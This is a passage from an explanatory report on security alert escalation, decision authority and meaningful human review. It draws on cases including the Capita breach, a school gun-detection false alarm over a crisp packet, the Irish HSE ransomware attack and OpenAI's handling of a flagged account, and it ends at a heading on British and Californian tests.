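| Time | Step | If nobody responds |
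|---|---|---|
| 18:40 | EDR software raises the alert. The SIEM finds the clerk on its list of payment approvers, sets the severity to P2, opens a ticket and calls the duty analyst | Software calls the second analyst at 18:50 |
| 18:50 | The duty analyst has not acknowledged, so the software calls the second analyst | Software calls the shift lead at 18:55 |
| 18:53 | The second analyst acknowledges and now owns the ticket | Software calls the shift lead at 19:10 if there is no verdict or request for help |
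| 19:08 | She can't rule out an attack and calls the on-call manager, who may authorise isolation of finance machines | She calls his deputy at 19:13 |
| 19:13 | The manager has not answered, so she calls the deputy | She calls the head of security at 19:18 |
| 19:15 | The deputy answers, repeats the request back to her and orders isolation | Software calls the head of security at 19:40 if the laptop is still connected |
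| 19:18 | The analyst isolates the laptop and checks in the EDR console that the command worked | As above |
| 19:25 | She tells the clerk and the head of accounts | Nothing, because these are notifications |
| 20:00 | She hands the ticket to a named analyst on the night shift, with the forty other machines still to check | She stays until he accepts it |

Two of the people in this example don't answer, but the SOC still isolates the laptop 38 minutes after the alert. The right-hand column is the easiest for organisations to leave out, because nobody needs it on a normal day. The simplest way to find the gaps is to run the escalation path as an exercise, preferably at night and without warning the people on the list.

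### Capita, March 2023

In March 2023 attackers stole data about 6,656,037 people from Capita, which runs pension schemes among other businesses. For some of these people the data included passport scans, bank details, health information or criminal record checks. In October 2025 Capita admitted breaching data protection law and agreed to pay £14 million, £8 million from the parent company and £6 million from its pensions subsidiary. The regulator had first proposed £45 million.

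The attack began at 07:52 on Wednesday 22 March, when an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file, probably without the employee realising. Eight minutes later, Capita's EDR software raised a P2 alert. At about 08:50 the system sent the SOC a second alert, warning that the SOC had missed the response target for the first. At 12:21 the attacker logged on to another machine with a domain administrator account, one of the most powerful kinds of account on a company network.

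At 13:06 on Thursday, the EDR software detected malware collecting usernames and passwords from the first computer's browsers. The SOC quarantined that computer at 18:07 on Friday, 58 hours and seven minutes after the first alert.

By then the attacker no longer needed it, and over the following days he explored the network from elsewhere. On 28 March staff noticed suspicious activity on three more devices and took them offline. Capita declared a major incident the next morning. That afternoon the attacker began copying data out, about 974 gigabytes in all. In the early hours of 31 March he released ransomware and started a mass password reset that affected 59,359 accounts.

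The detector worked, and the alert it sent was reasonably good. The ICO noted that the alert used plain English, such as "Threat Alert – High", "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation". It gave the computer's network address and pointed to the written procedure for the analyst to follow. The failure came after the alert reached the right team, when nobody acted on it.

The "missed SLA" warning should have caught this, but it went to the same SOC that had not dealt with the first alert. At the time, Capita often had only one analyst on each shift. If that analyst was too busy for the first alert, a second one only added to the workload. The warning was a notification, judged by what happens when the recipient does nothing. It would have been an escalation if it had gone to a manager who could call in another analyst, and it would have arrived three and a half hours before the attacker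 got the administrator account.

The warning may also have been too common to stand out. In March 2023, Capita's SOC responded to 24.8% of P2 alerts within the target. The figures for the previous four months were 26.4%, 23.1%, 19.3% and 28.6%. If the system sent a warning for every P2 alert that missed the target, analysts received one for about three in four P2 alerts.

Capita said that its SOC had been dealing with far more alerts than usual. This was partly true, since the daily number of P2 alerts in the first three weeks of March was twice the average, and the total was up by 22%. But the SOC had done worse in December and January, when it had fewer alerts, and no P1 alert was open on the morning of the attack to draw staff away. Capita missed its target for every level of alert in both the six months before the attack and the six months after. Senior managers knew that performance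 was a concern. They received a proposal for more funding in September 2022 and approved it in January 2023, two months before the attack.

The ICO cites industry estimates that a SOC with about 200 alerts a day needs three to five analysts per shift. Understaffing is probably a large part of the explanation, but may not be all of it. The published notice omits Capita's alert counts, so outsiders can't tell whether one analyst could have handled the P2 alerts by always taking them first. The ICO also named training and inefficient processes as possible causes, and criticised the SOC for checking incident statuses by hand.

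The severity level may have been wrong too. The malicious file had downloaded QakBot and Cobalt Strike, two tools that attackers often use before releasing ransomware, and the ICO thought detecting them should have raised the alert from P2 to P1. Capita said it had not connected the file with QakBot at the time. A higher level might have helped, but Capita was missing its P1 targets as well. Capita also said the password theft led its staff to escalate the alert, but the quarantine command came 29 hours after the theft.

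### Capita's objections

Capita disputed that the 58 hours had passed without a response. It said that the EDR software had stopped the malicious process immediately, and that the SOC had raised a ticket to remove the laptop from the network because it could not do so straight away. The ICO replied that Capita had not mentioned any of this in its earlier answers, and that the process had still run long enough to download both tools. The ICO does accept in its press release, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), that "some immediate automated action" took place.

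If there was such a ticket, Capita's path had a further step that nobody was timing. The SOC would have done its part by requesting the removal, while the laptop stayed connected for two days. The vendor advertised that the EDR software could quarantine a machine with a single click, so the obstacle was more likely how Capita had set up the product, or who had permission to use it, than the technology.

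The company also objected to being judged against its own one-hour target. It said the target was internal, deliberately ambitious and stricter than what it usually promised clients, and that no law or contract required it. The regulator answered that it has to look at how a company carries out the measures it has chosen, because the law requires appropriate organisational measures. *Preventing core technical failures*, a summary of the case by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists the missed target among the factors that made the failures more serious.

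Capita's objection deserves some sympathy. If a regulator can hold a company to its most ambitious internal targets, a cautious lawyer will recommend easier ones, which helps no one. The comparison with 16 other services partly answers this, because it gives the regulator a reason to call one hour reasonable even if Capita had never written it down. 58 hours would have missed even the slowest of those targets by more than two days.

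### What faster isolation would probably have prevented

The ICO concluded that if Capita had dealt with the alert within an hour, or at least within four, it would probably have confined the attack to a single computer and no data would have been stolen. "Probably" here means more likely than not, the legal standard known as the balance of probabilities.

The timeline supports this fairly well. The attacker started with an ordinary employee's account and logged on as an administrator four hours and 21 minutes after the alert. A SOC that met a four-hour target would have isolated the computer by noon, 21 minutes before that logon. He may have had another way in, or might have come back the next week through a different employee, but he would have had to start again.

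Isolating the first computer would have been much less effective after 12:21. Doing so at one o'clock that afternoon would have been 53 hours earlier than it actually happened, but the attacker would still have had an administrator account and a second machine. The SOC would have needed to find out where else he had been in order to remove him. The written procedure included that step, but the regulator could not establish whether anyone carried it out. Staff released the first computer from quarantine on 28 March after a virus scan found nothing, and the attacker did not begin copying data until the following afternoon. Capita therefore had almost five days after isolating the computer before the copying began, and a thorough search in that time might also have prevented the theft.

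The regulator fined Capita for two failures, one of which was how it passed on alerts. The other was that Capita had not properly separated its powerful administrator accounts from the rest of the network, which made it easier for the attacker to gain more access. Better separation would have given the SOC longer to respond.

After the attack, Capita more than doubled its number of SOC analysts. The ICO took this as evidence that it could have afforded to do so earlier.

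### An alert that somebody did answer

Timers and back-up contacts can't help when the recipient answers but misjudges the alert. In late 2013 criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in March 2014 that Target's malware-detection software had raised alerts before the card data began leaving the company, and that a monitoring team in Bangalore had passed them to the security operations centre in Minneapolis. Target said its staff had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up.

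An automatic re-escalation system would have treated those alerts as dealt with. It might have helped to require the recipient to record a reason for taking no action and send it back to whoever raised the alert. The Department for Education asks schools to log every triage decision, and the British government's role description for an *Incident Response Associate* includes keeping a log of all actions. Senders who can read the reason can spot a mistake in it, such as a belief that the affected machine holds no card data. They then need to be able to take the disagreement to someone with the authority to overrule the first recipient.

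## Who decides on a response and who answers for it

People need to know that they are allowed to overrule a colleague's judgement about an alert. Organisations often try to settle this by writing down who is "responsible" for what, but "responsible" can mean at least four different things.

Suppose the on-call manager's deputy orders the analyst to isolate the clerk's laptop on Friday evening, the invoice turns out to be genuine, and a payment misses its deadline. Several people could be called responsible:

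- Decision authority is the recognised power to order, refuse or cancel a response. Here the deputy had it.
- The duty to carry out a response belongs to whoever has to do the work once the order comes. That was the analyst, who gave the isolation command.
- Accountability inside the organisation means having to explain the result to a superior and accept the consequences, such as retraining or dismissal. The head of security might have to explain the missed payment to the finance director.
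- Legal liability means that a court or regulator can order someone to pay compensation or a fine, or to change how they work. If the supplier sued over the late payment, it would sue the company.

Different people normally hold different kinds of responsibility for a response. At Capita, a lone analyst often had the duty to respond, senior managers controlled the staffing, and the regulator fined the companies. Problems arise when someone has one kind of responsibility without another that it depends on. For example, an analyst can be made to explain why a laptop stayed connected even though she had no permission to isolate it.

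### Assigning three common actions

The table shows one reasonable arrangement for a company that buys some of its security monitoring from an outside provider. The system owner is the manager, such as the head of accounts, in charge of the business service a machine supports.

| Action | Analyst | SOC manager | System owner | Outside provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | Decides, and records the reason | Answers for the quality of closures, and can reopen them | Explains what is normal on the system | Decides if its contract covers triage, and gives the client its records |
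| Isolating an ordinary laptop | Decides under a standing permission, and carries it out | Answers for the decision, and can reverse it | Receives a notification | Isolates it if the contract allows, and otherwise calls the client |
| Shutting down a payment system | Supplies the evidence | Recommends a response, and answers for the advice | Decides, answers for the decision, and has technical staff carry it out | Advises, and acts only on the owner's order |

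The more a mistaken response would cost the company, the more the decision shifts from the analyst to the system owner. For example, the head of accounts knows what an hour without payments would cost but probably can't judge the logs, so she has to decide on evidence that somebody else collected. She can also refuse the proposed response, in which case the SOC should record her refusal, her reason and the time, because she has accepted a risk on the company's behalf and may later have to explain it.

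Of the mistakes possible with the three actions, wrongly closing an alert is the easiest to miss. The user of a wrongly isolated laptop will complain within minutes, but nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert until the attacker does some damage. Closing an alert also looks like the least serious of the three actions, and most SOCs leave it to junior staff. The SOC manager is therefore listed in the table as answerable for closures she did not make, which in practice means re-examining a sample of them.

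The table leaves out legal liability because liability doesn't follow job titles. A company and its provider can agree in a contract how to share the cost of a mistake, but someone harmed by the mistake who didn't sign that contract can usually still sue either of them.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Baltimore County Public Schools, in Maryland, introduced gun-detection software from the company Omnilert in 2023. The software examines images from more than 7,000 school cameras. According to the school system's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, staff in its Department of School Safety review each alert and either validate or cancel it. If they validate it, they notify the police. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

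On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating a bag of Doritos. At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert's gun detection software raised an alert. The company's monitoring team checked the image first, thought it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it within seconds, according to a company spokesman in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*.

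By 7:06 three people had reviewed the alert and cancelled it. They were the school system's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and a schools facilitator from the county police department.

At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School was over for the day, so he called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that several officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty bag he had put in his pocket.

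The school system had correctly decided that there was no gun, and a member of the police department had taken part in that decision. Armed officers from the same department arrived 17 minutes later.

### How the cancellation went unnoticed

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving complaints about the software, and The Baltimore Banner reported its findings. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal got it as a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could miss the text message with the cancellation. The principal reported watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and not noticing the cancellation until after police had cleared the school grounds.

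In a statement to WMAR-2 News for *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, Omnilert said that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The cancellation notices may well have been delivered, but nobody had to confirm reading them, so the safety staff had no way of knowing that the principal still believed there might be a gunman on the grounds.

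Sending an alert to more people makes this worse. Suppose each recipient has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation within ten minutes, independently of the others. With three recipients, the chance that all of them notice is 86%. With fifteen, it is 46%, so most cancellations would leave at least one person acting on old information. The 95% is invented, but in a system that sends thousands of alerts, someone will eventually miss a cancellation unless the system requires an acknowledgement from each person who could start a response.

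A second problem is that recipients pass alerts on to others. The principal told the resource officer, who told the precinct, which told the officers on patrol. Omnilert could send its cancellation to the original fifteen recipients, but it had no list of the people they had told. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general also found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, and that this could create dangerous situations.

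A cancellation therefore has to reach everyone who saw the alert and everyone they told about it. The simplest safeguard is probably a check just before officers leave. If the precinct had called the Department of School Safety, it would have learned that the alert was no longer open. Such a call takes about a minute, and that delay matters if there is a gunman, so the dispatcher could call while the officers are driving and radio them the answer.

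### Who had authority, and who was only being informed

On paper, the school system's procedure clearly gave the Department of School Safety the authority to validate or cancel an alert, and gave the police the duty to respond to a validated one. The principal was only to be informed.

In practice, the principal's role was less clear. A school system spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. The Baltimore Banner reported that she then clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with the central security staff. A principal with only a few minutes to respond to a possible gun could easily make the same mistake, since the spokeswoman made it with several days to check.

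Treating the alert as mere information was also unrealistic. Unlike the head of accounts with her offline laptop, a principal who hears that a student may have a gun can't be expected to do nothing, and anyone is free to call the police about a suspected gunman. An informational copy would have to make it obvious that someone else is handling the alert. It could give the reviewer's name and phone number and promise a result within two minutes. Better still, the system could hold the principal's copy until the review ends, though this would delay the warning when the gun is real.

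Charles County's school system, in southern Maryland, also bought Omnilert's software in 2023, but sends the alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," Jason Stoddard, its director of school safety, told The Baltimore Banner. His team reviews each alert before involving the police, and can send a principal a picture to ask who a student is. Stoddard said that his district had had no false positives, but he also described following up on students with toy weapons, so he may have meant that no false alert had led to a police response.

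Sending alerts to fewer people also has a disadvantage, because fewer people can catch a mistaken cancellation. The three people who looked at the Kenwood image were right, but if they had cancelled an alert about a real gun, a principal who recognised the danger would have been the best chance of correcting them. A principal should be able to challenge a cancellation, but through the person who made it, so that they are at least discussing the same facts. After the incident, Baltimore County told administrators with concerns to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools.

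### What set off the detector

Omnilert and the inspector general gave different accounts of the false alert. The company's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen was holding it, and said most people would think it looked like a gun even if they knew it wasn't one. The company declined to publish the image, citing its privacy policy. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips.

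In passages quoted by The Baltimore Banner, investigators for the inspector general attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, which held an "unidentified item" near his hip or pocket. They concluded that the software had not detected a crisp packet as a threat.

These accounts overlap, since both include the way he held the object, and the unidentified item may have been the packet. The difference matters for preventing a repeat. If the colours of the bag caused the mistake, the company could train the model on more pictures of snack packaging. If the way he held it was the cause, the same mistake could happen with a phone or a pair of gloves.

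The inspector general found no sign of racial bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and their movement, not race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, did not accept this finding. Davis also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white. The inspector's reasoning does not fully support the conclusion, because software without any information about race can still make more mistakes with some people than others, for instance if its training images contained few people with dark skin. Comparing false-alert rates between groups would show whether it does. Davis's question about the principal concerns a human decision, so no test of the software could answer it.

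### The findings and the school system's defence

The inspector general recommended that the safety department reconsider how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that executive staff and police train together on the procedures twice a year. Investigators heard that principals had been trained in person before the software went live, but could not verify this because nobody produced attendance records.

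The app should help a principal who has zoomed in on an image, as long as it shows the cancellation over the image, but it can't help a patrol officer who heard about the alert by radio.

The school system said the report confirmed its own review and that it would adopt the recommendations. It had already retrained all administrators and its police partners in November. Its superintendent, Myriam Rogers, had earlier defended the software in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, saying it had worked as intended by raising an alert for people to check.

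This is a fair description of the detector. The school system bought software that flags possible guns for people to review, and the reviewers judged this alert correctly within two minutes. But an organisation that buys such a detector also chooses who receives its alerts, in what format, and what happens after an alert is cancelled. The school system was responsible for those choices, and they failed at Kenwood.

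Fewer than 1% of Omnilert's alerts in the county required a call to police, according to the inspector general. As with the licence-plate alerts in Oakland, an alert can be correct without needing a police response, for example when it detects an officer's holstered gun, so this figure is not equivalent to the false-positive rate of more than 99% that several news reports have given. An unreviewed alert is still very likely to be harmless, which is a strong reason for a principal to wait for the result of the review.

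### The students' lawsuit

Allen and the three friends who were with him sued in November 2026. No court has yet tested their allegations. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026) lists the defendants as Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education, the principal, the executive director of school safety and several police officers. The claims include unreasonable search and seizure, negligence, false arrest and false imprisonment. The students want damages and an order barring the school system from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures.

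The complaint describes a more serious event than the first reports did. It alleges that at least six police cars came to the school and that officers ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The original alert allegedly had a confidence rating of 90%. The complaint also alleges that more than ten minutes after the cancellation, the principal took a screenshot of the alert and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. It quotes messages in which the two later joked about the chips.

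If the screenshot account is right, it explains how the cancellation got lost, since a screenshot doesn't update when the alert's status changes. The suit claims that the officers had the picture and failed to look at it before drawing their guns, WMAR-2 News reported.

The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that the principal had overridden the cancellation, and asked whether she had the authority to do so. According to the inspector general, however, she hadn't noticed the cancellation. The court may have to decide which account is right. A deliberate override would point to the principal's own judgement, while a missed message would point more towards the people who designed the notifications. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips* reports second-hand that the principal's message described the object as something that "might not" be a weapon. If so,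 that doubt didn't reach the officers, who were responding to a report of a person with a weapon.

Omnilert is also being sued for the opposite error. Landymore reports in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that a survivor of a school shooting in Tennessee is suing the company and the firm that installed its system, because the system failed to detect the attacker's handgun. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system passes every possible firearm to trained reviewers, because the company regards a missed gun as the worst error it could make. This policy is sensible, and it also suits the company legally, because the customer has to make the next decision when Omnilert forwards a doubtful image. The customer therefore needs enough trained reviewers, and needs to know that the system it bought leaves this decision to them.

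### When a provider detects and a customer decides

Providers divide this work differently. VOLT, another company that sells camera-based detection, employs reviewers who decide whether to alert school officials or the local authorities, according to Education Week (2025). Omnilert's customers can use the company's reviewers or check the alerts themselves. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) points out that no weapon-detection system is fully accurate, so a person has to verify every alert. School systems told the centre that having a provider do this costs extra. A school that buys this service still has to decide whose verdict counts if it and the provider disagree, as happened at Kenwood.

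The same split caused much greater harm in Ireland. The Health Service Executive (HSE), which has more than 130,000 staff, runs the country's public health service. On 14 May 2021 criminals attacked it with ransomware, and it lost the use of its IT systems nationwide. Thirty-one of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy. Full recovery took four months, according to a briefing by the US health department, HHS.

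The HSE's board commissioned an independent review from the consultancy PwC. The review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), found several missed opportunities to detect the Conti ransomware attack. According to a press summary carried by MITRE (2021), the HSE failed to respond to several alerts in the weeks after someone opened a malicious email.

Some of the warnings came from outside the HSE. The timeline in the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) records that Beaumont Hospital in Dublin noticed malicious activity and alerted the HSE on 12 May, two days before the ransomware attack. On 13 May the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team about unhandled threats since 7 May on at least 16 machines. The security team asked for the servers to be restarted.

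The supplier could detect and report the threats, but the HSE had authority over its own servers. From the supplier's side, the job was done once it had sent the email. Restarting a server is a normal remedy for a technical fault, but it works poorly against an intruder, who can often get back in. Vumetric's *Irish Health Service ransomware attack happened after one staffer opened malware-ridden email* (2021) quotes PwC's conclusion that the warning signs "did not result in a cybersecurity incident and investigation initiated by the HSE".

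According to PwC's findings, as reported by The Stack, the HSE had no chief information security officer, no "single responsible owner for cybersecurity" at senior level, and no written procedures for responding to an incident. Suppliers therefore had no designated senior person to whom they could escalate an alert, and it was unclear who should start an investigation. The structure of the health service made this harder, because some Irish hospitals are legally separate from the HSE but share connections with its network. An attacker could move between these organisations more easily than staff could agree on a decision across them.

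A named owner might still have misjudged the warnings, as Target's staff did. But the supplier would have known whom to call, and whom to call next if that person only restarted the servers. A contract can name the customer's decision-maker and a deputy, and state which findings require a phone call instead of an email.

### A flagged account that the police never heard about

At Kenwood, the police responded to an alert that reviewers had cancelled. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is accused of not alerting the police when it should have. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 without telling the police.

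OpenAI confirmed this in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at the company, wrote that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. After the shooting, it discovered that the user had used a second account.

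The two questions require different kinds of authority. OpenAI can ban an account on its own service, as an analyst can isolate a laptop, but only the police can visit someone's home or seize a gun. By keeping the matter inside the company, OpenAI in effect made the police's decision as well as its own, with much less information than the police could have gathered. But a company that reported every disturbing conversation would send officers to many harmless people, and Kenwood shows what such a visit can be like. O'Leary also cited users' privacy.

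OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today, an admission that the old threshold was too high for this case. But a referral might not have prevented the shooting eight months later.

OpenAI and the plaintiffs dispute who made the decision. Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the user a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. WXXI News' *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) also quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who called it "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, was involved in the original decision, and said that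 public relations had played no part. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for negligence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers reached the correct verdict and someone with more authority rejected it. The remedy would then be to change who decides, because a better threshold would not have helped. If OpenAI is right, its reviewers applied a rule that was too strict, and changing the rule was the right remedy. The letter to the minister doesn't show which account is correct, because it attributes the decision only to "we" and "OpenAI". A record of who decided, what recommendation they received and their reasons would settle the question.

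### Blaming the nearest human

Making a named person answer for the outcome of every alert can lead to unfair blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compared human operators to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame, even with little control over what happened, while the technology and the company behind it keep their reputations.

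One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Much of the early blame fell on the control-room operators, who had not realised that a valve was stuck open. But the indicator light on their panel showed only whether the system had sent the valve a command to close, not whether the valve had closed.

Kenwood partly fits this argument. After the false alert, Omnilert said that its system had "operated as designed", and the superintendent said that the program had done its job. That left the principal, who had missed a text message, as the obvious person to blame. She had not chosen to receive unreviewed alerts, or to have cancellations arrive as separate messages that were easy to overlook. But she could have waited until she reached the safety staff, and if the messages quoted in the lawsuit are genuine, she chose to joke about the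 incident afterwards. Elish's argument explains why blame may fall too heavily on one person, but that person may still have made mistakes.

Despite Elish's argument, somebody still has to decide how to respond. People facing an alert about an intruder or a gun can't wait for a committee to agree on how to share the blame, and without a named decision-maker the alert may get the same response as the warnings to the HSE did. Naming a person also gives everyone else someone to ask and, if necessary, overrule. Some SOC practitioners worry about the same lack of clear responsibility when they ask who would answer for an AI system's error.

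Both arguments can be right, because the decision-maker need not be the only person who answers for the result. A school system can name the safety officer on duty as the one person who validates or cancels alerts, and require that officer to explain the decision after a mistake. It can also hold a senior manager accountable for the conditions in which the officer had to decide, including the staffing, the training and the design of the messages. Omnilert would have to explain why a zoomed-in image could hide a cancellation.

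Whether it is fair to hold a named person to account depends on whether she had enough information and time to decide differently, and whether anyone would have accepted a refusal. A reviewer who gets three seconds and one blurred image, and who has to justify every cancellation but no confirmations, is poorly placed to stop a bad response. Putting her name on the decision gives the organisation somebody to blame but does not improve the decision.

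## What counts as analysing an alert before action

An organisation that promises human review of every alert before action could mean that someone spends an hour reading the logs or just clicks a button. A person has analysed an alert before action if she reached her own verdict from evidence before the response began, and the response depended on that verdict. A click alone does not meet this standard. Review before action is an arrangement that holds back every response until a person has analysed the alert in this way.

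Four conditions make the definition easier to check:

- The reviewer understands what the system's output means.
- She examines evidence beyond that output.
- She has time to do so.
- She can change the outcome.

An organisation can arrange the training, the time and the authority in advance, but the reviewer decides each time whether to examine the evidence. A reviewer who meets all four conditions can still be wrong. Target's staff may well have met them when they dismissed the malware alerts in 2013.

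### Why each condition is needed

The reviewer needs to know what triggers the software, what it can't detect, and roughly how often alerts of that kind turn out to be harmless. Otherwise she might take "firearm, 95%" to mean a 95% chance of a gun. She doesn't need to know how the software works inside.

A reviewer needs evidence beyond the system's output, because a verdict that rests on the output alone can only repeat it. If PowerShell downloads something after a clerk opens an invoice, rereading the alert doesn't settle whether an attack took place, but a log of what PowerShell downloaded or a call to the clerk might. With a camera, the output is the label, the score and the box around the object. The image counts as evidence because a person can interpret it differently from the model. It is weaker evidence than a view from a second camera, though, since bad light may mislead the model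 and the reviewer in the same way.

A workable test is whether the reviewer looked at anything that could have changed her verdict, since nobody can fix in advance how much evidence is enough. For the familiar exchange-rate spreadsheet, confirming that the file and the address still match those in the notes may be enough.

The time an analyst has for each alert depends on her workload as well as on any limit for a single alert. If a SOC gives one analyst 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift, she has an average of 72 seconds for each, even if its policy allows more. By comparison, triage in Eindhoven took an estimated ten minutes.

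Finally, if the response goes ahead whatever the analyst finds, her analysis can't protect anyone from a mistaken response. She doesn't need the final say, as long as whoever has it decides on her evidence. She also has to be able to reopen an alert that the software rated as harmless, and refusing a response has to be as easy as approving it.

### Four reviewers

Suppose an AI tool recommends isolating the clerk's laptop, and the SOC's policy requires human review first. Four different people might do the review:

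| Reviewer | Understands the output | Examines other evidence | Has time | Can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only a score and clicks "approve" | Perhaps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reads only the AI's own summary | Perhaps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks the logs but can't cancel the response | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has the evidence and the authority, but ten seconds | Yes | Barely | No | Yes |

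A reviewer who sees only an alert's score cannot analyse the alert, however much expertise or time she has. She can only compare the score with a threshold, which software does faster.

The AI's summary is harder to judge because a good one may contain the right evidence. But an analyst who reads only the summary can't tell whether the tool misread one log or ignored another. She starts to analyse the alert when she opens the log entries behind the most important claims and searches for something the tool didn't mention. In the university SOC where a language-model agent drafts the verdicts, human analysis of a ticket therefore depends on what the analyst does between opening the agent's report and closing the ticket.

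Even a proper analysis counts as review before action only if the reviewer can still cancel the response. If the software isolates a clerk's laptop while a reviewer reads the logs, her verdict may get the clerk reconnected sooner, but it doesn't meet a policy that requires a check before the laptop goes offline.

Ten seconds may be enough to recognise a uniformed police officer with a holstered gun, but it is rarely enough to judge a dark object in a student's hand and never enough to read a laptop's logs. A reviewer with a time limit therefore needs an option for "I can't tell yet". The organisation also has to decide whether the software should wait when the time runs out, which gives the reviewer longer for difficult cases, or go ahead, which treats her silence as approval.

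### Approval, monitoring and audit

Organisations also use "human review" for three other arrangements, all of them useful, that need not involve any analysis before action.

Approval is permission for a response. In the Friday evening example, the manager's deputy approved the isolation without opening a log, which was reasonable because the analyst had already examined the evidence. If nobody has examined the evidence, approval is a formality. Three managers who each read only the same score have not analysed the alert, so adding approvers doesn't help.

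When an analyst monitors automated actions with the power to stop them, the software isolates machines unless she intervenes, and she may be watching dozens of these actions. If she does nothing, the action goes ahead, whether she judged it correct or was looking at another screen. She can be just as inattentive when the software waits for her approval, but the machine stays connected until she clicks to approve.

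An audit examines alerts and responses afterwards, so it can uncover a faulty rule or a careless reviewer but can't help the employee who lost an evening's work. It is also likely to miss rare mistakes. If a SOC closed 1,000 alerts and got two of them wrong, an auditor who re-examines 50 at random has only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes.

A ticket marked "human reviewed" could mean any of these. It would be more informative if it recorded what evidence the reviewer opened, whether the software waited for her verdict before acting, and what happened because of that verdict.

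### Laws on automated decisions about people

Lawmakers have written their own tests of human review, mostly for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. These tests apply to some security work, but not to most of it.

EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* reproduces the best-known test, Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises.

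Dismissing an employee because software flagged her as a data thief would almost certainly be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, and locking a customer out of his bank account after a fraud alert probably would be too. Isolating a work laptop for an afternoon or blocking an address at the firewall probably isn't. Article 22 rarely restricts SOC responses because most of them are aimed at machines.

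The word "solely" leaves open whether a single click by a person is enough to take a decision outside the article. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, quotes guidelines from European data protection authorities that address this. Under those guidelines, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The AEPD also published its own questions for testing a reviewer. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists competence first, including whether the reviewer has the authority or an assigned task that allows her to modify the decision. Guidelines like these are advice on how to read the law, but a company that ignores them will struggle to defend itself to the regulators who wrote them.

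The EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted the article broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case after a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the order reproduced by Michalsons. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the practice.

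A company that sells fraud scores could be in SCHUFA's position if banks lock nearly every account above a certain score, even if a bank employee clicks "lock" each time. A court might reason similarly about a single organisation whose analysts approve every account lock that an AI tool recommends, but the judgment did not settle this. Near-total agreement is weak evidence by itself that reviewers aren't analysing the alerts, because careful reviewers would also agree nearly every time with a very accurate tool.

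### The British and Californian tests

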